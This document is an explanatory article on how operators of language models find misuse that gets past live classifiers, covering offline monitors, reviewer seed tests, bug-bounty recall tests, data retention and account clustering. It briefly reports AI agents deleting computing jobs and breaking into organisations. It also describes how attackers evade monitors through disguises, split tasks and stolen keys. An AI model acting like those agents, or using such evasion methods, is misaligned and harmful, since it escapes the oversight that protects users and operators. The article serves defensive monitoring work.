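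Seeds also help reviewers stay alert. Someone who sees only one real case in 25,000 conversations will find it hard to keep reading carefully. Airport screeners have the same problem, so some X-ray machines occasionally show them an image of a weapon that isn't in the bag. The operator should replace its seeds often, or reviewers will learn to recognise the seeds instead of the misuse.

Adding seeds directly to the queue tests only the reviewers. To test the earlier steps, the operator can send some seeds through the live service from test accounts and check that the ones the classifier allows reach the pool sampled for review. The operator may find that the system doesn't store attachments, or that the reviewers' screen cuts off long conversations before the harmful part. Faults like these would cause even excellent reviewers to label misuse as harmless.

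Because the operator has to write or collect the seeds, they mostly resemble misuse it already understands. Reviewers who catch 90% of the seeds may catch far less of the misuse disguised in unfamiliar ways. Red-teamers can make the test harder by writing new seeds that get past the current classifier, preferably without having seen the reviewers' training examples.

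## Slower, stronger classifiers run after the fact

Human reviewers can read only a small sample of ten million conversations a day, but an offline monitor, which runs on stored traffic, can score all of them. When the monitor flags a conversation that the live classifier allowed, the operator has a possible bypass to investigate.

### Why a second look finds more

A live classifier has to produce a result while the user waits. In its October 2024 plan, Anthropic described an output classifier that updates its score as the model writes, so it has to score an answer before the answer is complete. A monitor processes the finished exchange and can take ten minutes without delaying the user, so the operator can use a much larger model.

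A false alarm from the monitor also does less harm than one from the live classifier, because it takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time instead of blocking an honest user. The operator can therefore set the monitor's threshold lower and catch more misuse, though reviewers will have more to read.

A monitor can also read an account's earlier conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. In one conversation, a user asks about a weakness in a company's software. In another, the same user asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could come from a system administrator, but together they look more like preparation for an attack.

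Stored traffic also lets the operator check for bypasses it learns about later. If one turns up on a public forum today, the operator can search the past month's traffic for people who were already using it.

The drawback is that the attacker already has the answer by the time the monitor reads it.

### From stored traffic to a reviewer's queue

Running a large model on all traffic is expensive, so operators can use a cascade. In Anthropic's 2024 plan, a small model (Claude 3 Haiku) would scan the traffic and pass anything suspicious to a larger one (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Human reviewers would handle cases that needed judgment.

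In the running example, a bypass has cut the live classifier's recall to 60%, which leaves 400 cases of misuse a day in the allowed traffic. Suppose each model in the cascade detects 90% of the misuse it checks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations.

| | Conversations | Misuse among them |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed traffic | 9,994,400 | 400 |
| Flagged by the small model | 100,300 | 360 |
| Also flagged by the large model | 1,320 | 324 |

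About a quarter of the conversations in the final queue are misuse. At two minutes per conversation, reviewers could read the whole queue in 44 hours. If they read a random sample instead, they would need more than 800 hours on average to find a single miss. If the large model costs 20 times as much per conversation as the small one, the cascade costs about 6% as much as running the large model on all the traffic.

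These figures depend on the two models making unrelated mistakes. If the small model mistakenly flags a virology student's homework, the large one may well flag it too. If the large model wrongly confirmed 20% of the small model's false alarms instead of 1%, the queue would grow to about 20,000 conversations.

Before reviewers start, the operator should compare the monitor's flags with the live classifier's log. If the log has no entry for a flagged conversation, the live classifier probably never checked it, which is a coverage gap rather than a bypass. The operator should also remove duplicate flags, as with user reports.

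### What operators have described and measured

Anthropic's public position on offline monitoring has changed more than once. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) called it "an important backstop" for the live classifiers guarding against biological weapons. Anthropic planned to use it to measure false positives and how often people got past those classifiers, and to find jailbreaks for retraining.

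Nine months later, in its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had "de-emphasized" offline monitoring because it hadn't found the monitoring "actionable enough to prioritize". The company said it had learned of jailbreaks through its bug bounty and outside red-teaming, and didn't credit the monitor with finding any.

Anthropic didn't explain why the results were hard to act on, but part of the reason may be that weapons requests are rare. If the live classifier misses ten such requests a day, the cascade above would find about eight of them, along with the same 1,000 false alarms. Reviewers would spend about 34 hours a day on a queue of requests, more than 99% of them harmless.

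In June 2026, however, Anthropic began requiring customers of its most capable models to let it store their traffic for 30 days. It said this was because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one prompt, or an espionage or extortion campaign. This is compatible with the February statement, which concerned chemical and biological weapons. Cyberattacks and extortion are probably more common and involve more requests, so a monitor has more to find.

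The most detailed figures in the August 2026 risk report cover Anthropic's internal use of its models. According to ai.rud.is, the company's monitors scan all the reasoning from some common types of AI agent, 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, and 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which models use tools. A second stage filters out false positives, leaving about 50 cases a week for researchers to read.

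The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, the monitor would have about a one in ten chance of reading at least one of 50 bad conversations, and a 95% chance would require about 1,500. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents. This should help Anthropic catch its own agents misbehaving, but it doesn't show how well the company detects misuse by customers.

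A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking this internal system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

When Anthropic searched its contractors' conversations, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged roughly one transcript for every 110,000 exchanges, so a strong model can evidently keep the queue of transcripts short enough for people to read.

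Stored transcripts help operators detect misuse only if someone runs a monitor on them. thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour in its logs, because the company already had transcripts of Claude breaking into three organisations but found them only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look.

### Shared blind spots

If the live classifier and the monitor each miss 10% of misuse and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of misuse gets past both. But if the operator trains both on the same examples, they may miss the same cases, and the monitor would then catch nothing that the live classifier missed.

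For classifiers with miss rates a and b, the share that both miss is

joint miss rate = ab + r√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b))

where r is the correlation between their misses. With both rates at 10%, this simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09r. Out of 1,000 cases of misuse, the live classifier misses 100, and the monitor finds some share of those.

| Correlation (r) | Both miss | Live misses that the monitor finds |
|---|---|---|
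| 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 45% |
| 1 | 100 | 0% |

The monitor's overall recall is 90% in every row, so testing it on a general collection of misuse wouldn't reveal the problem. The operator needs to know the monitor's recall on the cases the live classifier missed, but those are hard to find.

### Testing the monitor on paid attackers

A bug bounty supplies such cases, which is why Anthropic planned in May 2025 to run its monitoring on bounty traffic. The February 2026 report describes how the bounty works. Participants use a free, separate version of the model and try to get answers to eight harmful biology questions. An automatic grader checks whether each answer is informative enough to count as a success. The operator can then calculate

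monitor's recall on live misses = successful attacks the monitor flags / all successful attacks

If participants succeed in 200 conversations and the monitor flags 170, its recall is 85%, with a margin of about five points either way. That margin is misleading if the 200 conversations use only 12 different methods. Suppose the monitor catches nine methods every time and never catches the other three. The operator would do better to report that it detects nine of the 12 methods, or 75%, with a range of roughly 43% to 95%.

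The operator has to hide from the monitor which accounts belong to the bounty. It also has to measure false alarms on ordinary traffic, because otherwise a monitor that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Finally, the operator has to keep the test cases out of the monitor's training data. Anthropic says it can train on participants' attempts, and a monitor trained on them might just learn to recognise the eight questions. Training on earlier months and testing on later ones, with new questions, would give a fairer result.

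Unlike real attackers, bounty participants also have no reason to hide from the monitor, because they are paid only to beat the live classifier. The test may therefore overestimate the monitor's recall. External evaluators might provide harder cases, but Anthropic switches off storage for outside evaluations where it can. This protects the testers' work but leaves nothing for a monitor to check afterwards.

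No operator appears to have published a result from this test. The closest figures are for live classifiers and come from Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards report. Anthropic collected attacks that had succeeded in bounty testing of an early version of its system, keeping those that drew at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. An older classifier system blocked 93.1% of them, and the version Anthropic was about to release blocked 98.3%.

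### How different the two classifiers can be

The older system missed 6.9% of the attacks and the newer one missed 1.7%, so the newer system caught at least 75% of the attacks that the older one missed, even if the older one also missed everything that got past the newer one. Retraining and redesign can therefore remove much of the overlap in what the two systems miss. But these attackers had been working against an early version and had no chance to adapt to the new one, so the overlap might be larger for fresh attacks.

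An operator can also use a general model with written instructions as its monitor, without training it on the live classifier's examples. Anthropic did this in its search with Sonnet 5. Of the transcripts the model marked, 95% came from the company's own teams or from red-teaming, which suggests that it can recognise the kind of request it was looking for. However, the live classifiers had been off, so nobody had needed to disguise requests to get past them. The search is therefore poor evidence of how well the model detects disguised requests.

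Operators can also make the two classifiers differ by building one on features from inside the guarded model. A disguise that changes a request's wording may leave the model's internal representation of it largely unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues gave their internal probe slightly more weight than the second classifier in the final score, which suggests that each contributed something the other lacked. A monitor that reads one question at a time would probably still miss the split tasks that Brown and colleagues studied, because most of the pieces look harmless in the model's internal representations too.

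Reading an account's history addresses that problem more directly, because the questions together contain information that no single one does. The best evidence is Anthropic's report that it caught attackers with stolen accounts or keys this way, although the company hasn't said how many similar ones it missed.

Attackers also have less chance to adapt to a monitor, because they don't see its verdict on each attempt. A disguise tuned against the live classifier may also evade a similar monitor, so this advantage is larger when the two differ.

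### Summaries of summaries

An account's history can be too long for a model to read at once, especially when the user has an AI operate a computer and each session contains hundreds of clicks and screenshots. In 2025 Anthropic described monitoring such use with hierarchical summarisation, in which a model summarises each interaction and then summarises the summaries. The operator looks for harm in the resulting summaries.

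Suppose an account runs 2,000 sessions of 5,000 words each in a month, or ten million words in total. Summarizing each session in 50 words reduces this to 100,000 words. Combining those summaries in groups of 50 gives 40 summaries of perhaps 150 words each, or 6,000 words in all. A large model can judge that in one pass, and a person can read it in half an hour.

The combined summary can reveal harm that no single session shows. In one session, the account might open a website, register a profile and like a post, as a software tester or an ordinary user would. If the top-level summary describes 2,000 new profiles that all liked posts by the same seller, the account is probably running a fake-engagement business. The reviewer can then confirm this by checking individual sessions. Because the method doesn't start from a list of known disguises, it can also find kinds of misuse the operator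 didn't anticipate.

Each summary omits details, and a second-level summary can't recover what the first left out. If a session contains one dangerous step among 300 routine ones, the first summary may mention only the routine work. An attacker can also mislead the summariser, for instance by presenting data theft as a backup. Instructing the model to record the user's actions separately from their stated reasons should reduce that risk. The operator can test this by planting known harmful steps in long sessions and counting how many appear in the final summary.

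The method works on one account at a time unless the operator combines summaries from several accounts. Clio, a related Anthropic tool, groups conversations from many users by similarity.

### What the monitor is allowed to read

Operators can run a monitor only on the data they have stored. According to ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee whose use of the models wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task, and one of the agents it started deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent made a mistake, but has no record to confirm that.

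Many business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the operator doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Live classifiers still check this traffic, but offline monitors can't, because no text is stored. An attacker who steals such a customer's access key also avoids offline monitoring.

By April 2026 Anthropic had finished an internal report on how changing its retention policies could improve its safeguards. Two months later it introduced the 30-day rule with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements and also applied to traffic through other companies' clouds. In its August risk report, Anthropic predicted the decision would be unpopular and said it posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow.

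Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists some of customers' practical objections. A company that adds a new holder of sensitive data may have to notify all its own customers and change their contracts. Other rules limit who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety, so even a well-meaning reviewer at Anthropic might not be allowed to read them. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* quotes a similar objection from OpenAI, that mandatory storage can conflict with customers' own security duties and with their promises to the people they serve.

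Anthropic first responded by promising not to train models on the data, to log every instance of human access, and to delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases". A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, objected that "almost" would let the company keep data for as long as it liked. The current terms are more specific.

As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the rule to every version of Fable and Mythos from 5 to 5.2. Anthropic stores prompts and answers for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep them. Automated systems review the data by default. Eligible businesses can use the Fable models with zero retention for internal applications until a permanent alternative is ready.

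### Traffic through other companies' clouds

Many customers reach a model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so the operator's monitor depends on what those companies store and pass on. On Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, customers who want to use a model that requires data retention have to choose a setting that lets Amazon share the data with the model's developer. If the account is set to zero retention, Amazon blocks the request and returns an error. Blocking these requests makes a gap in monitoring less likely than if the model answered them and nobody stored the exchange.

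If an operator stores only flagged traffic, a later check can miss the evasions it is meant to find. Amazon's documentation, as quoted in Hacker News' *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*, provided for keeping traffic from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for up to 30 days if a classifier had flagged it. A monitor that reads flagged traffic can rule out false alarms and investigate known suspects, but it will miss disguised misuse that the classifier never flagged, which is the usual form of adaptive evasion. An operator could catch more of this misuse by setting a much lower threshold for storing traffic than for blocking it.

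Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to confirm that its live classifiers block the same content on all three. An operator could use the same prompts to test a monitor by also checking that each one was stored and flagged.

### Leaving the data with the customer

Both companies now offer to monitor data that the customer keeps. OpenAI previewed its version, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026, and Anthropic followed with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes Anthropic's change as a retreat after pressure from business customers. Anthropic's automated systems will still analyse a rolling window of stored traffic, which the customer can hold in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys.

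The two companies agree that the window is necessary because unusual activity is "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour", as Sholto Douglas of Anthropic put it in The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. Neither company has published detection rates for its new system. Anthropic planned to introduce its system in phases from autumn 2026.

Letting customers hold the stored data addresses much of the privacy objection, but it gives the operator less to learn from. OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. Anthropic's system also sends flags to the customer, whose staff can review them without anyone at Anthropic reading the conversation.

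This works well against a thief with a stolen key, because the customer wants to catch the thief and knows what its employees normally do. It works less well when the customer's own staff are responsible, or when the main concern is the bypass itself. An operator that receives an alert marked "cyber, high severity" knows that something got through but can't retrain a classifier on that label alone. Retraining requires the text, or at least a description of the method, and a bank's lawyers, for example, may not let the bank share either.

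When each company stores its own conversations, an attacker who uses keys stolen from five companies leaves part of the evidence with each of them. OpenAI could notice five alerts of the same category in one week, but it couldn't check whether the conversations used the same bypass unless the companies agreed to share them.

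## Clustering accounts and conversations

An attacker can make each message look harmless, but using a bypass on a large scale usually takes many accounts. Accounts that one person or program controls tend to behave alike, so clustering lets reviewers judge similar accounts together.

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps in which Claude secretly played about three quarters of the people users met. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked with at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to the model resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and Anthropic says the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange.

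Operators can group accounts by actor, using timing, network addresses, payments and registration details. They can also group conversations by content (what users ask for) or technique (how they phrase or disguise it). These methods find different things. Anthropic reports that Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, silently forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the accounts shared the work evenly, each sent fewer than six requests a day. The customers wanted unrelated things, so grouping by content would not have brought their requests together. Grouping accounts by their origins is more useful in such a case.

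### Accounts that act at the same time

Researchers at Duke University and Facebook built SynchroTrap, a system that groups accounts that do the same things at about the same times. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) introduces the system with the example of 450 Facebook accounts that uploaded photos advertising diet pills. Over a week, these accounts uploaded in bursts and switched among a few network addresses. The uploads of 450 ordinary accounts were spread over many more times and addresses.

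The researchers think that attackers act together because of costs and deadlines. An attacker has a limited number of machines, and a customer who buys 10,000 followers wants them by a certain date.

The system works in six steps:

1. It separates actions by type, such as uploading photos or liking pages, because accounts that cooperate in one activity may not cooperate in others.
2. It records each action as an account, a time and an object. The object is something the attacker can't easily vary, such as a shared network address or the page that a customer has paid to promote.
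3. It counts two accounts' actions as a match if they involve the same object and happen within a set time of each other, for example an hour.
4. It calculates how similar each pair of accounts was over a longer period, such as a week.
5. It links every pair whose similarity exceeds a cut-off, and treats all accounts that connect through such links as one cluster.
6. It discards small clusters. Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts, because almost every account in larger clusters turned out to be malicious.

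The similarity in step 4 is the Jaccard index, the share of the two accounts' combined actions that match:

similarity = matches / (actions of A + actions of B − matches)

Suppose four accounts upload photos from the same address in one week. A and C upload ten each, B uploads eight and D uploads twelve.

| Pair | Matches | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| B and C | 6 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
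| A and C | 4 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
| A and D | 2 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| C and D | 2 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| B and D | 1 | 1/19 = 0.05 |

With a cut-off of 0.4, A, B and C form a cluster and D stays out. A and C are in the same cluster, although their similarity is only 0.25, because both resemble B. A cut-off of 0.6 would break up the cluster, and one of 0.08 would add D. Facebook keeps its actual settings confidential.

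Comparing every pair of Facebook's 600 million daily users would be impossible, so the system compares only accounts that share an object. On 200 machines, each day's comparisons took a few hours, and combining a week's results took about 15 more hours.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns with more than two million accounts.

| Activity | Campaigns | Accounts | Missed by Facebook's other methods | Confirmed malicious in samples |
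|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking pages | 201 | 730,000 | 76% | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | 531 | 589,000 | 89% | 99.7% |
| Logging in | 321 | 564,000 | 98% | 100% |
| Installing apps | 74 | 164,000 | No earlier method | 100% |
| Uploading photos | 29 | 120,000 | No earlier method | 100% |

Facebook's other methods mostly looked for sudden changes in activity, so accounts that kept a steady pace could avoid them. The high shares in the fourth column show how much a second kind of evidence can add, but not how many of these attackers had deliberately slowed down to avoid detection. Facebook's own staff produced the confirmation rates by inspecting random samples of unstated size. These samples contained only detected accounts, so they can't be used to measure recall.

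### Evading the timing check

Attackers can respond by spreading their actions over more hours or more addresses. Two things restrain them in practice: more addresses cost money, and slower attacks can miss deadlines. Cao and colleagues also derive a theoretical limit that applies even to an attacker with unlimited accounts. They divide the week into time windows and show that the number of accounts that can use one address undetected is at most the number of ways to choose half of the windows. With one-hour windows, there are 168 in a week and the limit is about 2 × 10⁴⁹ accounts, which is too high to matter in practice.

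After SynchroTrap's first month, the weekly number of accounts it caught liking pages and following on Instagram fell, then settled at around 100,000. The researchers suspect that attackers ran out of accounts or paused. The attackers may also have learned to spread their actions out. Operators can't tell which explanation is right from a count of detected accounts, just as they can't from a count of flags.

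An operator can detect an attacker's accounts from the machines they share, even if the accounts post nothing malicious. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) describes a system that does this for accounts run by botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one person's control. The system's developers tested it on a webmail service and four social networks. An operator could use this kind of evidence to find accounts that an attacker is keeping in reserve.

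Grouping accounts at registration can be faster still, because the operator doesn't have to wait a week to observe their behaviour. Forty new accounts from one IP address on one day might belong to a company's new staff, but if all forty email addresses are a first name, a surname and four digits, a program probably created them. An attacker can vary the pattern, but has to do so in every field on the form, including payment.

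### Grouping conversations by content

A language-model operator can also compare what users ask for. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, turns a large set of conversations into a map of topics (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, *Clio*, 2024).

A small model summarises each conversation by answering a question such as "What does the user want done?" Another model converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then groups the embeddings into clusters. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats until the clusters barely change. A stronger model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description. The system then groups related clusters under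 broader headings, so that an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to a narrow topic such as bulk content for search engines.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $48.81 at 2024 prices, with summaries accounting for more than 90% of that. At that rate, processing all ten million conversations in the running example would cost about $4,900 a day. Processing a 1% sample would cost far less, but the sample would include only about four of the 400 conversations the classifier misses each day, too few to form a cluster.

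When Anthropic uses Clio to study ordinary use, it tells the models to leave private details out of summaries and descriptions, drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and has a model delete any cluster whose description still contains private information. For safety investigations, the company switches off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and it can trace results back to accounts. A minimum size would hide small groups of accounts, which are often what investigators are looking for. Only a few authorised employees can see the results of these investigations.

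One safety run produced a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords about the same topic. Staff examined the accounts, concluded that they were a coordinated spam operation, and removed them. No single conversation broke the rules or contained anything a classifier should have flagged, so the spammers had not evaded a classifier. Clustering revealed a coverage gap that better training of the classifier would not have closed.

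### High concern, few flags

Clio can also show where a classifier misses misuse. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score a random sample of conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning each one was. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, so differences in concern scores accounted for about half of the variation in flag rates.

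The clusters where the measures disagree are the useful ones. With invented figures, the comparison might look like this:

| Cluster | Average concern | Flagged | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet help | 1.1 | 0.1% | Harmless, correctly allowed |
| Requests for stolen card data | 4.3 | 85% | Misuse, mostly caught |
| Résumé advice | 1.2 | 20% | False alarms |
| Translation of explicit stories | 3.9 | 4% | Misses |

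To decide which cluster to review first, an operator can estimate how many flags are missing from each. If clusters with an average concern of 3.9 usually have 60% of their conversations flagged, a cluster of 500 conversations with that average should have about 300 flags. If only 4% are flagged, it has 20, so about 280 are missing.

Anthropic's classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, which its rules prohibit. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a cluster about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in one about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged résumé advice, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

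These were failures of the classifiers, but it isn't clear that anyone had adapted to them, since a person who asks for a translation may simply want one. The operator can look for adaptation by checking whether the same accounts first asked for explicit stories directly and switched to translation after being blocked. A missing flag also doesn't prove that the user got a harmful answer, since the model may have refused or another safeguard may have acted.

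Repeating the comparison over time can help an operator explain a fall in flags. If the number of highly concerning conversations in a cluster stays the same while the flagged share drops from 60% to 20%, attackers have probably learned to evade the classifier. The operator should use the same scoring model and clusters throughout, because changing either could produce a similar shift.

A bypass that makes up only a small part of a cluster may barely raise the cluster's average score. If five conversations out of 100 score 5 and the rest score 1, the average is just 1.2. Anthropic left clusters that averaged below 1.75 out of its published chart to make it easier to read. If a cluster contains only scores of 1 and 5, about 19% of its conversations must score 5 for the average to reach 1.75. Operators should also look at the share of unflagged conversations that score 4 or 5.

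### How far to trust the clusters

Anthropic tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages, written to fit 20 known categories. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set of concerning conversations in 18 categories, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to overlap between categories and partly to the models' tendency to avoid such material, which affected both the invented conversations and Clio's summaries of them.

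Employees also checked summaries of 200 real conversations and found 96% accurate. Most errors came from long conversations about several subjects, where the summary sometimes left one out. When that happened, the summary usually kept the more harmful request, which is better for a safety team than omitting it.

These tests measure how well Clio sorts topics. They are weaker evidence about disguised misuse, which the invented conversations were not meant to imitate. The test of the concern score has the same limitation. On the 200 conversations, the model's ranking agreed well with that of human reviewers (rank correlation 0.84). But half were a random sample, probably with little misuse, and the classifiers had already flagged the other half. The test therefore included few, if any, conversations in which a disguise had fooled the classifier, which are the cases that matter most here. If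 the same disguise also fools the scoring model, the cluster will have low concern and few flags, and it will look like harmless traffic.

### Grouping by technique

People who use the same bypass may ask for different things, such as malware or a forged document, so grouping requests by content will separate these users. The operator has to compare the form of their requests to group them together.

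Clio can group conversations by structure if its first model summarises the user's style of prompting instead of the topic. In one case, Clio found many accounts that used the same complex prompt structure to get sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic says some of the operations it found this way used formats that a search for matching text would have missed.

An operator with labelled examples of several bypasses can train a model to recognise which one produced a request. This shows how widely each bypass has spread and which accounts use it, even if they have no address or payment method in common. The model needs a "none of these" category, because otherwise it will assign every new bypass to the most similar known one. The operator can test that category by leaving a known bypass out of the training data and counting how many of its requests the model puts there. Clustering the requests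 in the "none of these" category may then reveal a new bypass.

Clustering could also connect an attacker's experiments to later use. Anthropic's September report describes an AI lab that sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different method of getting Claude to reveal its internal reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful methods in a larger campaign. An operator that had grouped the successful tests by technique might have recognised the campaign even if the lab had switched to entirely new accounts.

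A shared evasion technique is weak evidence that accounts have the same owner, because hundreds of unrelated people may use a bypass posted on a public forum. Operators should fix the classifier to catch the technique whoever uses it, but they need evidence about the accounts themselves before treating them as one organisation.

### How operations came to light in 2026

Anthropic's threat report covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes how the company learned of some of the cases and what its classifiers did in a few.

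| Operation | How Anthropic learned of it | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Political posts in Kenya, in batches of exactly 50 | Tip from OpenAI | Not stated |
| Fake news in Bangladesh, from 29 accounts | Internal investigation | Not stated |
| Pro-Russian radio content in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside investigators | Refused one request to name people as militants |
| Grant application to enhance the chikungunya virus | Biology classifier | Blocked the requests |
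| Grant application on poxviruses | Not stated; logins came from proxies shared with a banned account farm | Allowed the work as dual-use |

In the chikungunya case, one blocked request led Anthropic to a whole network. The classifier had worked, but Anthropic investigated further because the proposed research was to take place at a military research institute. It found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The platform sent their traffic through a service that kept no data, and it passed requests that Claude refused to a competitor's model, so researchers could still get an answer.

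None of the five biology cases in the report clearly meets the definition of adaptive evasion. In two, the classifiers blocked the most dangerous work, and one of those researchers turned to older, weaker models with fewer safeguards. In the other three, the classifiers allowed the work because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known biological weapons, not to stop scientists from studying new toxins or weakened viruses. The company concludes that a classifier can't tell good intentions from bad in such research, and that operators need to know who the user is. This is a reasonable inference, but it also supports Anthropic's case for storing customer data and for limiting its best biology models to approved users.

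The largest networks in the report belonged to companies copying Claude. Developers often train a small model on a larger one's answers, a method called distillation, but Anthropic's terms bar competitors from doing this with Claude. After a first disclosure in February 2026, Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese labs. It notes that OpenAI has warned of such copying since early 2025 and that Google published a threat tracker on it in 2026.

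The biggest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba, reached nearly three million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or around 850 per account. When Anthropic banned a pool of almost 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some accounts in that pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies used the same resellers. A cluster of accounts that share proxies and payment methods may therefore contain several actors, and one actor may use several clusters. Anthropic now tries to trace such activity to an organisation instead of banning accounts one at a time.

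All of this comes from Anthropic, which competes with the labs it accuses, and outsiders can't check most of its evidence. The report covers the cases the company considered most notable, so it is a poor guide to how often clustering succeeds. It also gives little information about how long most operations ran before anyone noticed.

### Innocent people in a cluster

Even a very precise system harms many people if it acts on millions of accounts. If Facebook's samples were representative, about 1% of the 730,000 accounts that SynchroTrap caught liking pages were innocent, or about 7,300 people in a month. The Instagram figures add about 1,800.

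Clustering can wrongly flag people who share a network. Facebook saw a few IP addresses that each served more than 100,000 users a day. If 300 pupils log in from their school's address at the start of the same five lessons every week, all their logins from that address match. Each pair of pupils then has a similarity of 1.0, and the group is larger than Facebook's minimum of 200. An operator can exempt addresses that it knows belong to schools and offices, but attackers may then look for ways to use those addresses.

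Many accounts in a malicious cluster belong to victims. Among the accounts that Facebook reviewed for promoting rogue apps, 28.6% were fake, while malware had taken over 42.9% and attackers had tricked the owners of another 21.4%. These percentages are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the sample may have been as small as 14 accounts. But if the pattern is roughly right, closing every account in such a cluster would mostly punish victims.

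Cao and colleagues describe milder responses. Facebook asked users in a cluster to solve a CAPTCHA or confirm a code sent by text message. It cancelled only actions that matched at least one action of every other account in the cluster, so a victim's own likes and photos were usually kept. Some attackers passed the checks, and between 5% and 15% of the accounts in each activity were caught twice.

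With language models, innocent people may share a template. Thousands of small businesses might use a writing tool that puts the same instructions before every request. In the Kenyan case, the person behind the political posts used the same template to advertise shops. If other marketers had copied that template, a cluster based on it would have included them too. Resellers create a similar problem, because Moonshot's customers thought they were using Kimi when their requests came from fraudulent Claude accounts.

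Anthropic says its staff review suspicious Clio clusters before it acts on them. Another of its searches shows why review is needed. In 30 days of activity linked to state institutions it considers hostile, the company found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, so treating everyone in the group as an attacker would have been wrong in most cases.

### Attackers who don't form a cluster

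A careful person with one account has no similar accounts to be grouped with. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, which is the case that weapons classifiers exist to prevent. Clustering can also miss small groups. The 29 accounts in Bangladesh would have fallen far below Facebook's minimum of 200, although they were still recognisable by their fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. For a lone user, reading the account's whole history is more promising than comparing it with other accounts.

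Accounts that people run by hand are harder to group than automated ones. *TrollMagnifier*, a study of state-sponsored accounts on Reddit, describes such accounts as harder to detect than traditional automated abuse. They talk with one another and with real users. People who write their own replies are also less likely to repeat the same text or act in the same minute.

Attackers can use stolen access keys to hide inside other people's accounts. Anthropic's report describes a French-speaking hacker who ran a month-long campaign against European political groups while switching among stolen keys to mix the traffic with that of the keys' owners. Comparing whole accounts would mostly compare the legitimate owners, so an operator would do better to split each account's traffic into sessions and cluster those. The hacker's sessions under five different keys may resemble one another more than they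 resemble the owners' work.

An attacker can also split the work among several AI companies. The dating-app studio used Claude for the conversations, a second model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third to make profile pictures. Each company saw only part of the fraud, and the parts that Anthropic didn't see would probably have looked even more ordinary.

### Sharing signals between companies

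Companies can counter this by sharing information. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation through a tip from OpenAI about people who had returned to OpenAI's platform after a ban. Anthropic told other labs how the dating-app studio had used their models. It also shares lists of domains, network addresses and fake profiles with social networks, which can see what happens to the content outside Claude.

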